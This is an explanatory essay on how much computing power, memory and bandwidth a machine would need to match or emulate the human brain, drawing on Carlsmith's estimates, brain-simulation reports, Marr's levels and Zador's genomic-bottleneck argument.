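# Understanding the brain and building a machine that matches it: computing power, memory and architecture

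## The question and the quantities involved

The human brain is a network of roughly 86 billion nerve cells, or neurons, which influence one another through somewhere between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion connections. Neuroscientists study how this network produces perception, memory, language and movement, and their account is far from complete. Engineers and computer scientists are trying to build machines that do what brains do. A full explanation of the brain would not be enough to produce such a machine. The machine would also have to store enough data, perform enough arithmetic and move data around fast enough, and somebody would have to manufacture the chips.

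Even if neuroscientists had a correct description of every mechanism in the brain, a working machine would still require equipment and content. A general theory would explain how people learn a language, for example, but it would not contain any particular speaker's vocabulary. How much of each the machine would need depends on what one means by understanding a brain and by matching it.

The answer matters to people who forecast when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach human ability, because several well-known forecasts start from the brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Power and Presence* (1998) that the growth of computing power sets the pace at which intelligent machines arrive, and predicted in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that cheap machines would have enough processing power and memory in the 2020s. The basic objection is that hardware does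 nothing without software. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a study for the grant-maker then called Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith estimated how much arithmetic would be enough for the brain's tasks, and warned that the right software "may be very hard to create". Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra drew on that analysis for a forecast nicknamed Bio Anchors, which centred on the 2050s. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a later post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, most of the forecast's contested assumptions held up, but its date now looks about twenty years too late.

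### Neurons, synapses, spikes and plasticity

A typical neuron has a cell body, branches called dendrites that receive signals, and a long fibre called the axon that carries signals away. Pumps in the cell's membrane keep the concentrations of charged atoms different inside and outside, which creates a voltage across the membrane. When that voltage reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, charged atoms rush in, and the voltage jumps briefly. This jump, called a spike, travels down the axon to the synapses, where the neuron meets other neurons. There it can trigger the release of chemicals that cross a narrow gap and shift the receiving neuron's voltage towards or away from its threshold.

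Modellers often summarise the expected size of that shift in a single number, the synaptic weight. The weight changes with past activity on both sides of the synapse, a process neuroscientists call plasticity. Some changes fade within seconds. Others last for hours or days, and researchers think the longer-lasting ones underlie learning and memory. Much of what a brain has learned therefore probably sits in its synapses, and a machine modelled on the brain must be able to rewrite its weights as well as read them.

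The basic picture leaves out chemicals that alter the activity of whole groups of cells, direct electrical junctions between neurons, and the brain's non-neuronal cells, which are about as numerous as its neurons. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, treat it as an open question which of these a faithful model needs.

Numbers of this size are easier to handle as powers of ten. The raised figure is the number of zeros, so 10³ is a thousand, 10⁶ a million, 10⁹ a billion, 10¹² a trillion and 10¹⁵ a thousand trillion. To multiply powers of ten, one adds the raised figures, so a thousand times a million is 10³ × 10⁶ = 10⁹. Computer engineers use the prefixes mega for 10⁶, giga for 10⁹, tera for 10¹² and peta for 10¹⁵. An "order of magnitude" is a factor of ten.

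The brain has about 8.6 × 10¹⁰ neurons and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. Even the neuron count is disputed. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, Goriely (2024) pointed out that the usual figure is an average over four male brains, which supports only a range of about 73 to 99 billion. A second study, of five female brains, gave 61 to 73 billion. Roberto Lent (2025), whose group did that second study, defended the usual figure in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*. The disagreement hardly matters for hardware, because 61 and 99 billion differ by a factor of only 1.6, while the usual range for synapses spans a factor of ten.

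### Arithmetic, storage and data movement

A computer's power is usually measured in FLOP/s, the number of floating-point operations it can perform per second. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers held in a format like scientific notation. The measure is convenient, but it leaves out memory and communication. As Carlsmith noted, a machine's arithmetic units sit idle if it cannot store the information it needs or get it to the right place in time.

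Memory capacity is the amount of data a machine can hold, in bytes. One byte is eight binary digits, which can represent 256 different values. Memory bandwidth is how fast data can move between memory and the arithmetic units, in bytes per second. Large machines consist of many chips, so they also need an interconnect, the links that carry data between chips.

In the Chinese supercomputer LineShine, fast memory is scarce, and data moves far more slowly between nodes than within them. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a node as a unit with two processors and a peak speed of about 120 trillion FLOP/s. It holds 64 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits in the same package as the processor, and 512 gigabytes of slower ordinary memory. The HBM delivers about 8 terabytes a second in total, while the node's network connections carry 0.2 terabytes a second, one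 fortieth as much.

### A network of a thousand neurons

For example, a brain-like network of a thousand neurons with a thousand synapses each has 10³ × 10³ = 10⁶ synapses. If each weight takes one byte, the weights fill 1 megabyte. If the machine updates every synapse once a millisecond, at one operation per update, it performs 10⁶ × 10³ = 10⁹ operations a second. Each update requires fetching one byte, so the machine must read about 1 gigabyte a second from memory. Writing changed weights back would double the traffic. Updating the neurons at the same rate adds only a million updates a second, a thousandth of the work on the synapses.

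The network therefore requires storage, arithmetic and data movement. These requirements are separate, because a design change can increase one without affecting another.

| Design | Storage | Operations per second | Data moved per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 1 megabyte | 1 billion | 1 gigabyte |
| Update every 0.1 milliseconds | 1 megabyte | 10 billion | 10 gigabytes |
| Four bytes per synapse | 4 megabytes | 1 billion | 4 gigabytes |
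| Ten operations per update | 1 megabyte | 10 billion | 1 gigabyte |
| Update a synapse only when a spike arrives, with one spike per neuron per second | 1 megabyte | 1 million | 1 megabyte |

These variations are realistic. Zanichelli and colleagues give 0.1 milliseconds as the typical step in simulations that update everything at fixed intervals. They write that updating only when spikes arrive can cut the arithmetic by a couple of orders of magnitude, but that the gain shrinks in dense networks that spike often, because tracking so many events adds work.

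One byte per synapse is also a low estimate of the memory a machine would need. In the example, every neuron connects to every neuron, so a weight's position in the table identifies the two cells it joins. Real brains are sparsely connected, so a simulator also has to record where each synapse leads. The design in *Dynamic Power Management for Neuromorphic Many-Core Systems* (2019) uses four bytes per synapse, with 16 bits for the weight and the rest mostly for the target neuron and the signal's delay. The simulator in *Scaling of a large-scale simulation of synchronous slow-wave and asynchronous awake-like activity* (2019) used 25 to 32 bytes per synapse, counting all the memory in use.

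### Running a network and training it

A finished theory of the brain would give the rule by which a synapse changes, but not the value each synapse has reached in a particular brain. To get the million weights, a builder would have to measure them in an existing brain, or start with a blank network and let it learn.

The second route is the usual one in AI. Training a network means exposing it to data and repeatedly adjusting its weights, which takes far more computation than running the finished network. Carlsmith cites ResNet-152, which performs about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one image but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. AlphaGo Zero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that plays the board game Go, played about 5 million games during training. A computer that could easily run a brain-like network might therefore be far too small to train one.

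Brain modellers have a similar step called fitting, in which they adjust a model's parameters until its behaviour agrees with recordings from living tissue. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate only the hardware needed to run such models. They considered a general figure for fitting unreliable because the computation required varies so much with the model, the data and the method.

### Binding constraints

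One of a project's requirements is the binding constraint if relaxing only that requirement would bring success sooner. A requirement can be expensive, difficult to meet and necessary without being binding.

A computer with half a megabyte of memory, a bandwidth of half a gigabyte a second and a speed of 4 billion operations a second cannot run the thousand-neuron network, because the network does not fit in memory. Memory capacity is the limit, so faster arithmetic would not help. With 2 megabytes of memory, the computer can run the network, but slowly. One second of network activity requires moving a gigabyte of data, which takes two seconds, and performing a billion operations, which takes a quarter of a second. If the computer can do both at the same time, the slower process sets the running time, so bandwidth is now the limit and doubling the arithmetic speed would gain nothing. If the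 bandwidth rises to 8 gigabytes a second, moving the data takes an eighth of a second. Arithmetic is then the limit, and doubling its speed halves the running time.

After that doubling, fetching and calculating take equally long, and speeding up only one of them doesn't make the machine any faster. Two constraints can therefore bind at the same time, and both must then be relaxed. If the machine had to fetch first and calculate afterwards, the two times would add up, and speeding up either one would help.

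Engineers have a standard way to tell whether arithmetic or memory bandwidth limits a calculation. They divide the number of operations by the number of bytes moved and compare the result with the same ratio for the machine. *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026) gives the example of a processor with 1 trillion FLOP/s and a bandwidth of 50 gigabytes a second, which needs 20 operations per byte to stay busy. The toy network performs one. If its weights came from main memory, the processor could use only a twentieth of its speed. (A single megabyte would in practice fit in the small, fast memory on the processor itself, but a much larger network would not.)

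The links between chips can also limit speed. *Mechanistic Critics for Sample-Efficient NPU Design-Space Exploration* (2026) compares three jobs on a machine with 10 trillion FLOP/s, a memory bandwidth of 2 terabytes a second and links that carry half a terabyte a second. A job with 2 operations per byte reaches only 4 trillion FLOP/s because of the memory bandwidth. A job with 20 operations per byte can use the full 10 trillion. The third job has 10 operations per byte, which would be enough to keep the arithmetic units busy, but it must also send a terabyte between chips. Its 2 trillion operations take a fifth of a second, while the transfer takes two seconds.

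Better chips do not always relieve the main bottleneck. When a language model writes text for a single user, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, it performs only one or two operations per byte, much like the toy network. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) compares two generations of AI chip, the A100 and the newer H100. The H100 has more arithmetic capacity and more bandwidth, but arithmetic capacity grew faster, so bandwidth limits a larger share of this work than it did on the A100.

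The same kind of shift appears in the largest brain simulations. On LineShine, Feng and colleagues ran a simplified model with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. The model needs the memory of at least 4,608 nodes to run. Adding nodes beyond that makes it run faster, and going from 4,608 to 18,432 nodes achieved 94% of the ideal fourfold speedup. With a model half the size, efficiency fell from 93% on 9,216 nodes to 71% on 18,432, because the machine could no longer fully overlap communication with calculation. Arithmetic speed was not the limit, since the full run sustained 24.4 petaFLOP/s, about 1% of the peak speed of the nodes it occupied.

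Feng and colleagues also found a way to use less memory by doing more computation. Instead of storing synapses, their program can recalculate them whenever a spike arrives, which cut memory use to 21.8% of the original in a test on 144 nodes. Carlsmith reports that the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich did something similar in an earlier simulation because he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the weights. The method works because the program generates the synapses at random and never changes them, so the same starting number always produces the same synapse. It would not work for weights that experience has shaped. The LineShine model has no plasticity because, according to Feng and colleagues, there is too little biological evidence to set the parameters of plasticity across a whole brain. A complete neuroscience would provide that evidence, but the machine would then have to store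 its synapses again, and memory could again become the limiting constraint.

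## What it means to understand, copy or match a brain

Understanding a machine can mean knowing what it is for, how it works, how it came to work that way, what it is made of, or what information it holds. An engineer could use each kind of knowledge to build something different, and each of these would need a different computer.

### Marr's three levels

The neuroscientist David Marr's book *Vision* (1982) set out the best-known way of separating these kinds of knowledge. Marr held that a full account of an information-processing system has three levels: the task it performs and why, the algorithm (the procedure it follows and how it represents its data), and the physical implementation. Marr's example was a cash register. Its task is addition, because addition has the properties shoppers expect of a bill, such as a total that does not depend on the order of the goods. Its algorithm may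 be the school method of adding digits from right to left and carrying, and its implementation may be gears or transistors.

An engineer who knows only the task has a specification and a way to test the result, but doesn't know a method or how many steps it will take. Adding two seven-digit numbers takes about seven steps by the school method, but can take nearly ten million if the machine counts up one at a time. An engineer who knows the algorithm can count its steps and run it on any hardware that is large enough. Daniel Hillis and Brian Silverman, for example, used Tinkertoys, a children's construction set, to build a machine that never loses at tic-tac-toe. An engineer who knows only the implementation can copy an adding machine part by part without realising that it adds.

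Researchers disagree about how well this scheme suits brains. Máté Lengyel defended it in *Marr's three levels of analysis are useful as a framework for neuroscience*, and Pillow (2024) argued against it in *Marr's three levels of analysis are not useful*. Pillow grants that starting from the task has worked for easy problems. For example, in 1948 Lloyd Jeffress worked out how a brain could locate a sound by delaying the signals from the two ears, long before biologists had evidence of such circuits. For hard problems such as recognising objects, Pillow argues, even stating the task usefully is difficult, and programs that learn from large datasets have overtaken the vision algorithms Marr proposed.

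Pillow also doubts that the levels can be separated in a brain as they can in a digital computer. This objection matters more to a builder, because if a brain's wiring is its computation, there may be no separate algorithm to extract and run on cheaper hardware. Even Marr did not treat the levels as wholly independent. He and Poggio noted in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry* that the choice of algorithm depends partly on the mechanisms available, so a procedure that suits neurons may suit chips badly. Some researchers question whether brains compute at all, which two neuroscientists and a philosopher discussed in The Transmitter's panel *Brains aren't computational machines, so what are they?* (2026).

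### A microprocessor studied as if it were a brain

Neuroscientists gather much of their data from cells and circuits and hope to infer the algorithm from it. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested whether common methods of analysis allow this inference. It applied them to a microprocessor, which engineers already understand completely.

Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I computer and a chip almost identical to the one in Atari's early video game console. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, traced all 3,510 transistors and the wires between them, and written a program that simulates the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours", and recorded what happened as each game started up. They counted each switch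 of a transistor from off to on as a spike.

| Analysis | What it recovered | What it missed or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Groups that store data, invert signals or control the chip's registers (its small internal stores) | The chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups do not explain how it computes |
| Removing one transistor at a time | 1,565 made no difference, 1,560 stopped all three games, and the other 385 stopped one or two | No transistor is specific to a game; each does a small part of a general job such as addition |
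| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A strong relationship for a few transistors | The five transistors shown as examples do not directly control brightness |
| Averaging activity over regions of the chip | Rhythms that look like those of a brain | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's | Some real influences, such as that of the registers on the accumulator, which holds results | It missed the accumulator's influence on the registers in Pitfall, and linked two independent parts of the decoder |
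| Reducing the activity of all transistors to six components | The chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory | How the chip uses these signals to process information |

A student of electrical engineering would explain that the chip repeats a cycle. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, sends the contents of registers to a circuit that adds or compares them, and stores the result. None of the analyses revealed this cycle, even though Jonas and Kording had complete data and could run any experiment they liked.

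The test was harsh in some ways. The chip was only starting up three games, which uses only part of what it can do, and Jonas and Kording thought removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had been repeating a single operation. They used well-established methods rather than the newest ones, and warned against generalising from processors to brains. In other ways, the chip was easier to study than a human brain. It is deterministic and has one type of component, whereas the brain has hundreds of types of neuron, which behave partly at random.

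For a builder, though, the study was partly a success. The wiring diagram and knowledge of what a single transistor does were enough to make a simulation that runs the games, and nobody had to find the adder first. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* argues that people will come to understand neuroscience by building brains in software, and quotes the physicist Richard Feynman: "What I cannot create, I do not understand." The chip example suggests that a working copy is not enough for understanding, although a copy allows experiments that would be impossible on the original.

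Jonas and Kording also report that the transistor-level simulator ran too slowly to play a game for any reasonable length of time. Programmers who know the chip's instruction set have written programs that run the same games at full speed on ordinary computers without simulating the transistors. In this case, understanding the machine at a higher level greatly reduced the computing power needed to reproduce what it does.

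### Learning rules and learned content

Marr's levels describe a finished system. In *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, Poggio (2012) added learning and evolution above them. He argued that an engineer who knows how a system learns to recognise objects can reproduce the ability without knowing which algorithm the system ends up with. Joel Leibo objected, in a remark printed with the paper, that nobody could give a complete description of a complex system at the level of learning. This is true, so the builder must supply the rest with data and the computation to learn from it.

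The builder also has to pick the right rule. In the same paper, Poggio wrote that deep learning networks, which later came to dominate computer vision, were "likely to be just a distraction".

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) illustrates the difference between knowing how to train a network and understanding how the trained network works. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, but the trained network consists of millions of weights. Anyone can inspect all of them, but Lillicrap and Kording say that neither they nor anyone they know can explain how the network tells a cat from a dog, beyond pointing at the weights.

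Lillicrap and Kording trace the difference to compressibility, meaning how much a description can be shortened and still work. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Go has no known short set of rules for playing well. Writers of instructional books have long tried to distil the game, but however many rules a player learns, the remaining ones still contain much information about how to play better. Lillicrap and Kording expect everyday human knowledge to be at least as hard to compress. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, and no general principle implies either fact. The researchers cite estimates that people recognise roughly 30,000 categories of object and know more than a megabyte of information about their own language.

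Physicists sometimes get around this kind of complexity. They can predict a gas's behaviour well from its temperature and pressure, without knowing the position of every atom. Some neuroscientists hope for a similar middle-level theory of the brain. Lillicrap and Kording reply that the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and their past soon stops affecting them, while each neuron may be unique and carry traces of events going back to birth. A middle-level theory might predict eye movements, but they doubt that a compact one could work in domains as complicated as recognising objects.

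They conclude that neuroscientists should ask how the brain learns to work instead of how it works. They may be too pessimistic about trained networks, and they allow that someone may yet find a compact language for describing such networks. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a review of more recent attempts, reports a growing collection of results but little agreement on an overall framework, even though researchers can measure and alter every internal operation of a language model.

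An engineer can do without such a framework. The weights alone are enough to run a trained network, though they give little help in building a different one. The learning code is enough to build many networks, provided someone pays for the training. A theory of how the brain learns would help engineers in the same way as the learning code.

### A short recipe for a very large machine

The human genome is a second example of a short description that produces something huge. *A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) compares the information in the genome with the information in the brain's wiring. The genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters. Each letter is one of four, so it takes two bits (binary digits) to record, and the whole genome holds at most about 6 × 10⁹ bits, or about 0.75 gigabytes.

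Zador assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 10³ synapses each, or 10¹⁴ in total. Identifying one target among 10¹¹ neurons takes about 37 bits, because 2³⁷ is slightly more than 10¹¹. A complete list of connections would therefore need 37 × 10¹⁴ = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460 terabytes, not counting the strength of each connection.

The list is about 600,000 times larger than the genome. Zador describes the gap as at least six orders of magnitude, slightly more than these figures give. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, including Zador, later put it at five to six orders of magnitude for the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (2024). If the brain has 10¹⁵ synapses, the gap is ten times wider. The worm *C. elegans* has no such gap, because its 302 neurons have about 91,000 possible connections and its genome can hold about 200 million bits.

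The human genome therefore cannot list the brain's connections. It has to encode rules for growing them, and rules can be very short. Zador's simplest example is a network in which every neuron connects to its four nearest neighbours. The rule takes one sentence whether the network has a thousand neurons or a trillion, but the trillion-neuron network needs a billion times as much memory and arithmetic. Likewise, even if a theory of the brain were short, running it could still need a large computer.

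A short rule can also take a lot of computation to carry out. Another of Zador's examples is the instruction to find the network that plays Go as well as possible. AlphaGo Zero needed millions of training games to follow roughly that instruction.

Shuvaev and colleagues tested whether a compact recipe can specify a network that does something useful from the start. They trained a network with about 600,000 weights to recognise handwritten digits, which it did with about 98% accuracy. They then trained a second network with about 2,000 weights, 322 times fewer, to act as the first one's genome. Given the labels of any two neurons in the large network, the small one outputs the strength of the connection between them. The large network generated this way recognised 94% of digits without further training. An even smaller genome, with 1,038-fold compression, still gave 79% accuracy. On colour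 photographs, 92-fold compression gave 76%, compared with 89% for the fully trained network.

These ratios are far below 600,000, and sorting small images is easy compared with what animals can do at birth. The experiment still shows that a short recipe can encode real ability. However, the large network still has to use all of its 600,000 weights to recognise a digit, so the recipe doesn't reduce the computation needed to run it. Recomputing each weight from the small network whenever it was needed would save memory but add arithmetic, much as recalculating synapses did in the LineShine simulation.

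Zador agrees with Lillicrap and Kording that the brain's recipe is short, but not about how much of an animal's ability comes from it. Zador concludes that most animal behaviour is innate, noting that a colt can walk within hours of birth and that spiders are born ready to hunt. Lillicrap and Kording stress what people learn from the world. The more of an animal's ability comes from its genome, the more a builder would gain from knowing the brain's wiring rules, and the less the machine would have to learn. But the genome is too small to contain facts about balloons or a person's childhood.

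### Simulation, emulation and task-equivalent machines

A builder can also aim for different things. A brain simulation, in the broad sense, is a program that runs equations for neurons and synapses at any level of detail. The LineShine run was one, although its network had learned nothing. An emulation is a simulation that reproduces a brain's internal causal steps closely enough to behave like that brain for the same reasons. A task-equivalent machine does the same tasks as well as a brain by any means, and need not contain anything resembling a neuron.

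Zanichelli and colleagues define simulation more narrowly, as a model that matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing the internal causes. This definition contrasts simulation with emulation, which in the broad sense is one kind of simulation.

Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may imitate the person's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it will most likely make something up. An emulation of the person's brain would recall the memory or report that there was none. The diary model is a simulation by their definition, but it is not a brain simulation in the broad sense, because it has no equations for the person's neurons. It is closer to a task-equivalent machine for one narrow task, writing like that person.

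The model fails because the diary contains too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. Someone who wrote 300 words a day for fifty years would leave about 5.5 million words, or 33 megabytes of text. At one byte per synapse, 10¹⁴ synapses hold 100 terabytes, three million times as much. Much of that may be noise or redundancy, but no improvement in the language model could recover memories that did not affect what the person wrote.

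Emulating a brain might not require understanding it at Marr's upper two levels. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) argued in *Whole Brain Emulation* that a database of low-level facts about the brain, together with the local rules by which its parts change, would be enough. The simulation of the game chip worked this way. But its makers knew exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs, and neuroscientists do not know this for every kind of neuron and synapse.

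Zanichelli and colleagues rate models on seven features: the accuracy of the wiring, the share of neurons included, the variety of cell types, plasticity, the detail of each neuron, chemical modulation and time resolution. They set a minimum that a model must meet to count as an emulation. They treat accuracy as a separate measurement, so an emulation could meet the minimum and still be inaccurate. They call a model "whole brain" only if it includes at least 90% of the brain's neurons.

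The hardware needed depends on the target. An emulation has to compute every mechanism that affects the brain's behaviour, including any that exist only because neurons are living cells. A task-equivalent machine can leave those out, so matching human abilities may take less computing power than emulating a brain.

Zador argued that what people want from an intelligent machine is so closely fitted to human capacities that only a machine structured like a brain could provide it. As evidence, Zador wrote in 2019 that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense. Language models have since passed a four-year-old in language and reasoning without copying the brain's wiring, which weakens the argument, at least for those abilities.

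### Fusion in stars and in reactors

Scientists explained how fusion powers stars long before engineers could put fusion to use. In 1938 and 1939 Hans Bethe, partly with Charles Critchfield, worked out the main reactions by which stars produce energy by turning hydrogen into helium. Physicists began serious work on controlled fusion around 1950. In December 2022, 83 years after Bethe's 1939 paper, the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a fuel target and got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy back. It was the first controlled fusion experiment to release more energy than the lasers delivered to the target. The lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the electricity supply for that shot, so the experiment was still far from a working power station.

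The delay depended on what people were trying to build. The United States set off a hydrogen bomb in 1952, only thirteen years after Bethe's paper. Releasing fusion energy proved much easier than releasing it steadily, in a vessel that survives, with a useful surplus over the energy put in.

The history of fusion supports the claim that decades can pass between a correct explanation and a working machine. Some of that delay came from gaps in the science, not just from inadequate equipment. Bethe had explained the reactions, but reactor designers also needed to know how hot, electrically charged gas behaves in a magnetic field, and the gas escaped in ways they had not foreseen. A "complete" theory of the brain might leave similar gaps if it explained natural brains but not the behaviour of the machines built to imitate them.

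Brain-like machines also differ from fusion power in ways that suggest the time between theory and working machine might be shorter. A star holds its fuel together with its own gravity, which a reactor cannot do. A brain, however, weighs about 1.4 kilograms and runs on about 20 watts at body temperature, so a compact version is known to be possible. A machine with only some human abilities can also be useful and earn money for the next one, whereas a fusion plant that uses more power than it produces is useless as a power station.

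What a particular brain has learned, unlike the behaviour of a star, could not be worked out from a few measurements. A physicist who knows a star's mass, composition and age can predict most of its behaviour, because one hydrogen nucleus is exactly like another.

### Cheaper methods than nature's

Fusion also illustrates the best argument on the other side, that a good theory may show how to do a job more efficiently than nature does. The Sun's main fusion reaction is so slow that the core releases less than 300 watts per cubic metre, less heat than the same volume of human bodies gives off. A reactor that copied this reaction would produce too little power to be useful. Because physicists understood nuclear reactions in general, they could instead choose deuterium and tritium, two heavier forms of hydrogen that fuse far more readily.

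A tic-tac-toe program that stored the best reply to every position would need a large table, while one that used the three rules would need almost no memory. A theory of the brain might allow a similar saving for some of the brain's work. If a brain uses millions of synapses for a task that has an equally simple solution, an engineer who understood the task could leave most of them out. Hardware estimates based on counting synapses would then be much too high for a task-equivalent machine.

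The savings would vary from one ability to another. Lillicrap and Kording cite the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head moves as a case where the world is simple and scientists have good models. But by their account, object-recognition networks trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, do not readily shrink below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. That is far fewer than the millions they start with, but still much more complex than three rules. They add that more compressed systems tend to perform worse in complex domains.

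Training can sometimes find a shorter method without any human theory. Researchers have seen networks apparently memorise their training examples for a long time, then abruptly start to handle new ones well. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, the network's internal complexity typically falls as this happens, as if a general method had replaced a list of answers. Such a replacement is possible only where the answers follow a pattern. A better theory of vision might greatly reduce the arithmetic needed to recognise a balloon, but the machine would still have to store what balloons look like and who tends to hold them.

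## How many operations per second a brain's work requires

Nobody knows the smallest number of operations per second a machine would need to do everything a human brain does. Finding it would require knowing the most efficient possible method for every task people can perform. Carlsmith took on the easier problem of estimating, from how the brain does its work, a number that would be enough. He compares this to estimating how many bricks it takes to bridge a river. If the existing bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 is enough, but a better design might need far fewer.

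He defines a task as turning certain inputs into certain outputs, such as reading a description of a software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour. The estimates are therefore for a machine that can do the same tasks as a brain, whether or not it is conscious. They assume the machine has the right software, and enough memory and bandwidth to keep its arithmetic units busy.

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods to estimate how many operations per second the brain's work requires. The mechanistic method adds up the work of the brain's cells. The functional method starts with a part of the brain whose job machines can already do and scales up to the whole brain. The limit method starts from the brain's energy supply, and the communication method starts from how much data its cells exchange.

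### Counting spikes at synapses

The mechanistic method relies on the principle that events inside a neuron can affect what a person does only if they change the signals the neuron sends to other cells. A model that reproduces those signals accurately can therefore leave out the rest of the cell's chemistry.

Most of the signals are spikes arriving at synapses, so the calculation starts by counting them. Neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and some older estimates used 100 as the average, but the brain does not have enough energy to sustain that rate. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses, and that 13 would take more than the whole body uses. Lennie's own estimate for the cortex was 0.16, or 0.94 if every assumption was chosen to minimize the energy needed per spike. Recordings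 from living animals mostly give averages between 0.01 and 10, but these may be too high because electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. Carlsmith settled on 0.1 to 1 spikes per second.

In the simplest model, each spike arriving at a synapse requires one operation, which adds the synapse's weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. Eight-bit numbers are probably precise enough for this, since Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated that a synapse's strength carries at least 4.7 bits of information. For the high estimate, Carlsmith allowed 100 operations per spike. Forty of these, a figure from Rahul Sarpeshkar, cover the way a real synapse's effect rises and fades over time, and the other 60 are a margin for anything else the simple model leaves out.

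| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 |
| Spikes received per second, whole brain | 10¹³ | 10¹⁵ |
| FLOP per spike received | 1 | 100 |
| FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

The machine must also work out when each neuron fires. The brain has at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but most neuron models need updating a thousand times a second or more, while a synapse needs updating only when a spike arrives. These two differences roughly cancel, so the work is not negligible. A popular model by Izhikevich takes 13 operations per millisecond for each neuron, or 13,000 a second. For 10¹¹ neurons, the round number Carlsmith uses, that comes to 1.3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The older Hodgkin–Huxley model, which calculates how ion channels in the membrane open and close, takes 120 operations for every tenth of a millisecond, which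 is 1.2 million a second per neuron, or 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the brain.

Synapses change with experience, so the machine has to compute those changes too. This is separate from training a network from scratch, which takes much more computation. Simple rules that strengthen or weaken a synapse based on recent activity on both sides take perhaps 3 to 5 operations per update. Gradient descent, the standard learning method in AI, roughly doubles the computation needed to run a network. Some theorists give each synapse several internal variables that change at different speeds, which might multiply the computation by as much as 30. Carlsmith judged that 1 to 100 operations per spike would cover all of these, though he considers learning one of the largest uncertainties in the method because neuroscientists do not agree on how the brain does it.

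He estimates that other kinds of signal add little, because many are slow or rare. For example, a nerve ending may need about 400 spikes to release one packet of neuropeptide, a type of signalling molecule that spreads between cells. By one estimate, each non-neuronal cell uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron, which suggests that these cells do not perform most of the computation.

Adding transmission, firing and learning gives about 3 × 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith rounds this to 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ because the inputs are too rough to justify the extra digit.

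The low estimates assume that a synapse needs no computation between spikes. In the thousand-neuron network described earlier, updating every synapse once a millisecond took a thousand times as much arithmetic as updating only when spikes arrived. Updating every synapse in a whole brain once a millisecond would require 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, even at one operation per update. If neurons fire ten times a second on average, the estimates based on spikes also rise by a factor of ten or more.

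The method could just as easily give an answer far too high. Suppose someone applied it to the V100, an AI chip Nvidia introduced in 2017, without knowing how the chip works. They might count 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors, each switching 10⁹ times a second, and conclude that the chip performs 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. It actually performs about 10¹⁴, or 200,000 times fewer. Similarly, one transistor-level simulation of the old game chip used about a million cycles of its host computer for each cycle of the chip.

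Neurons may be just as redundant. Emil Wärnberg and Arvind Kumar suggested that about ten variables capture most of the activity in a local network of thousands of neurons. Neurons are unreliable, so the brain may use many of them to represent something a computer could hold in one number. Carlsmith found the case for a lower requirement more convincing than the case for a higher one, and wrote that he would investigate this possibility first in any further work.

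### How the level of detail changes the answer

The more of the brain's physical detail a model includes, the more arithmetic it needs. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the requirements at several levels of detail for their 2008 roadmap to whole brain emulation.

| What the model tracks | FLOP/s for a human brain |
|---|---|
| Average activity in populations of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Individual neurons, synapses and spikes | 10¹⁸ |
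| Electrical currents and ion channels within each neuron | 10²² |
| Concentrations of the chemicals involved in metabolism | 10²⁵ |
| States of protein complexes | 10²⁷ |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ |

These estimates are rough, even for this subject. Carlsmith points out that the figure for spiking neurons doesn't match the roadmap's own method, which would give 10¹⁹ operations per second (10¹⁵ synapses × 10 operations × 1,000 updates per second). Both figures are above his own range, mainly because the roadmap's method updates every synapse at every step.

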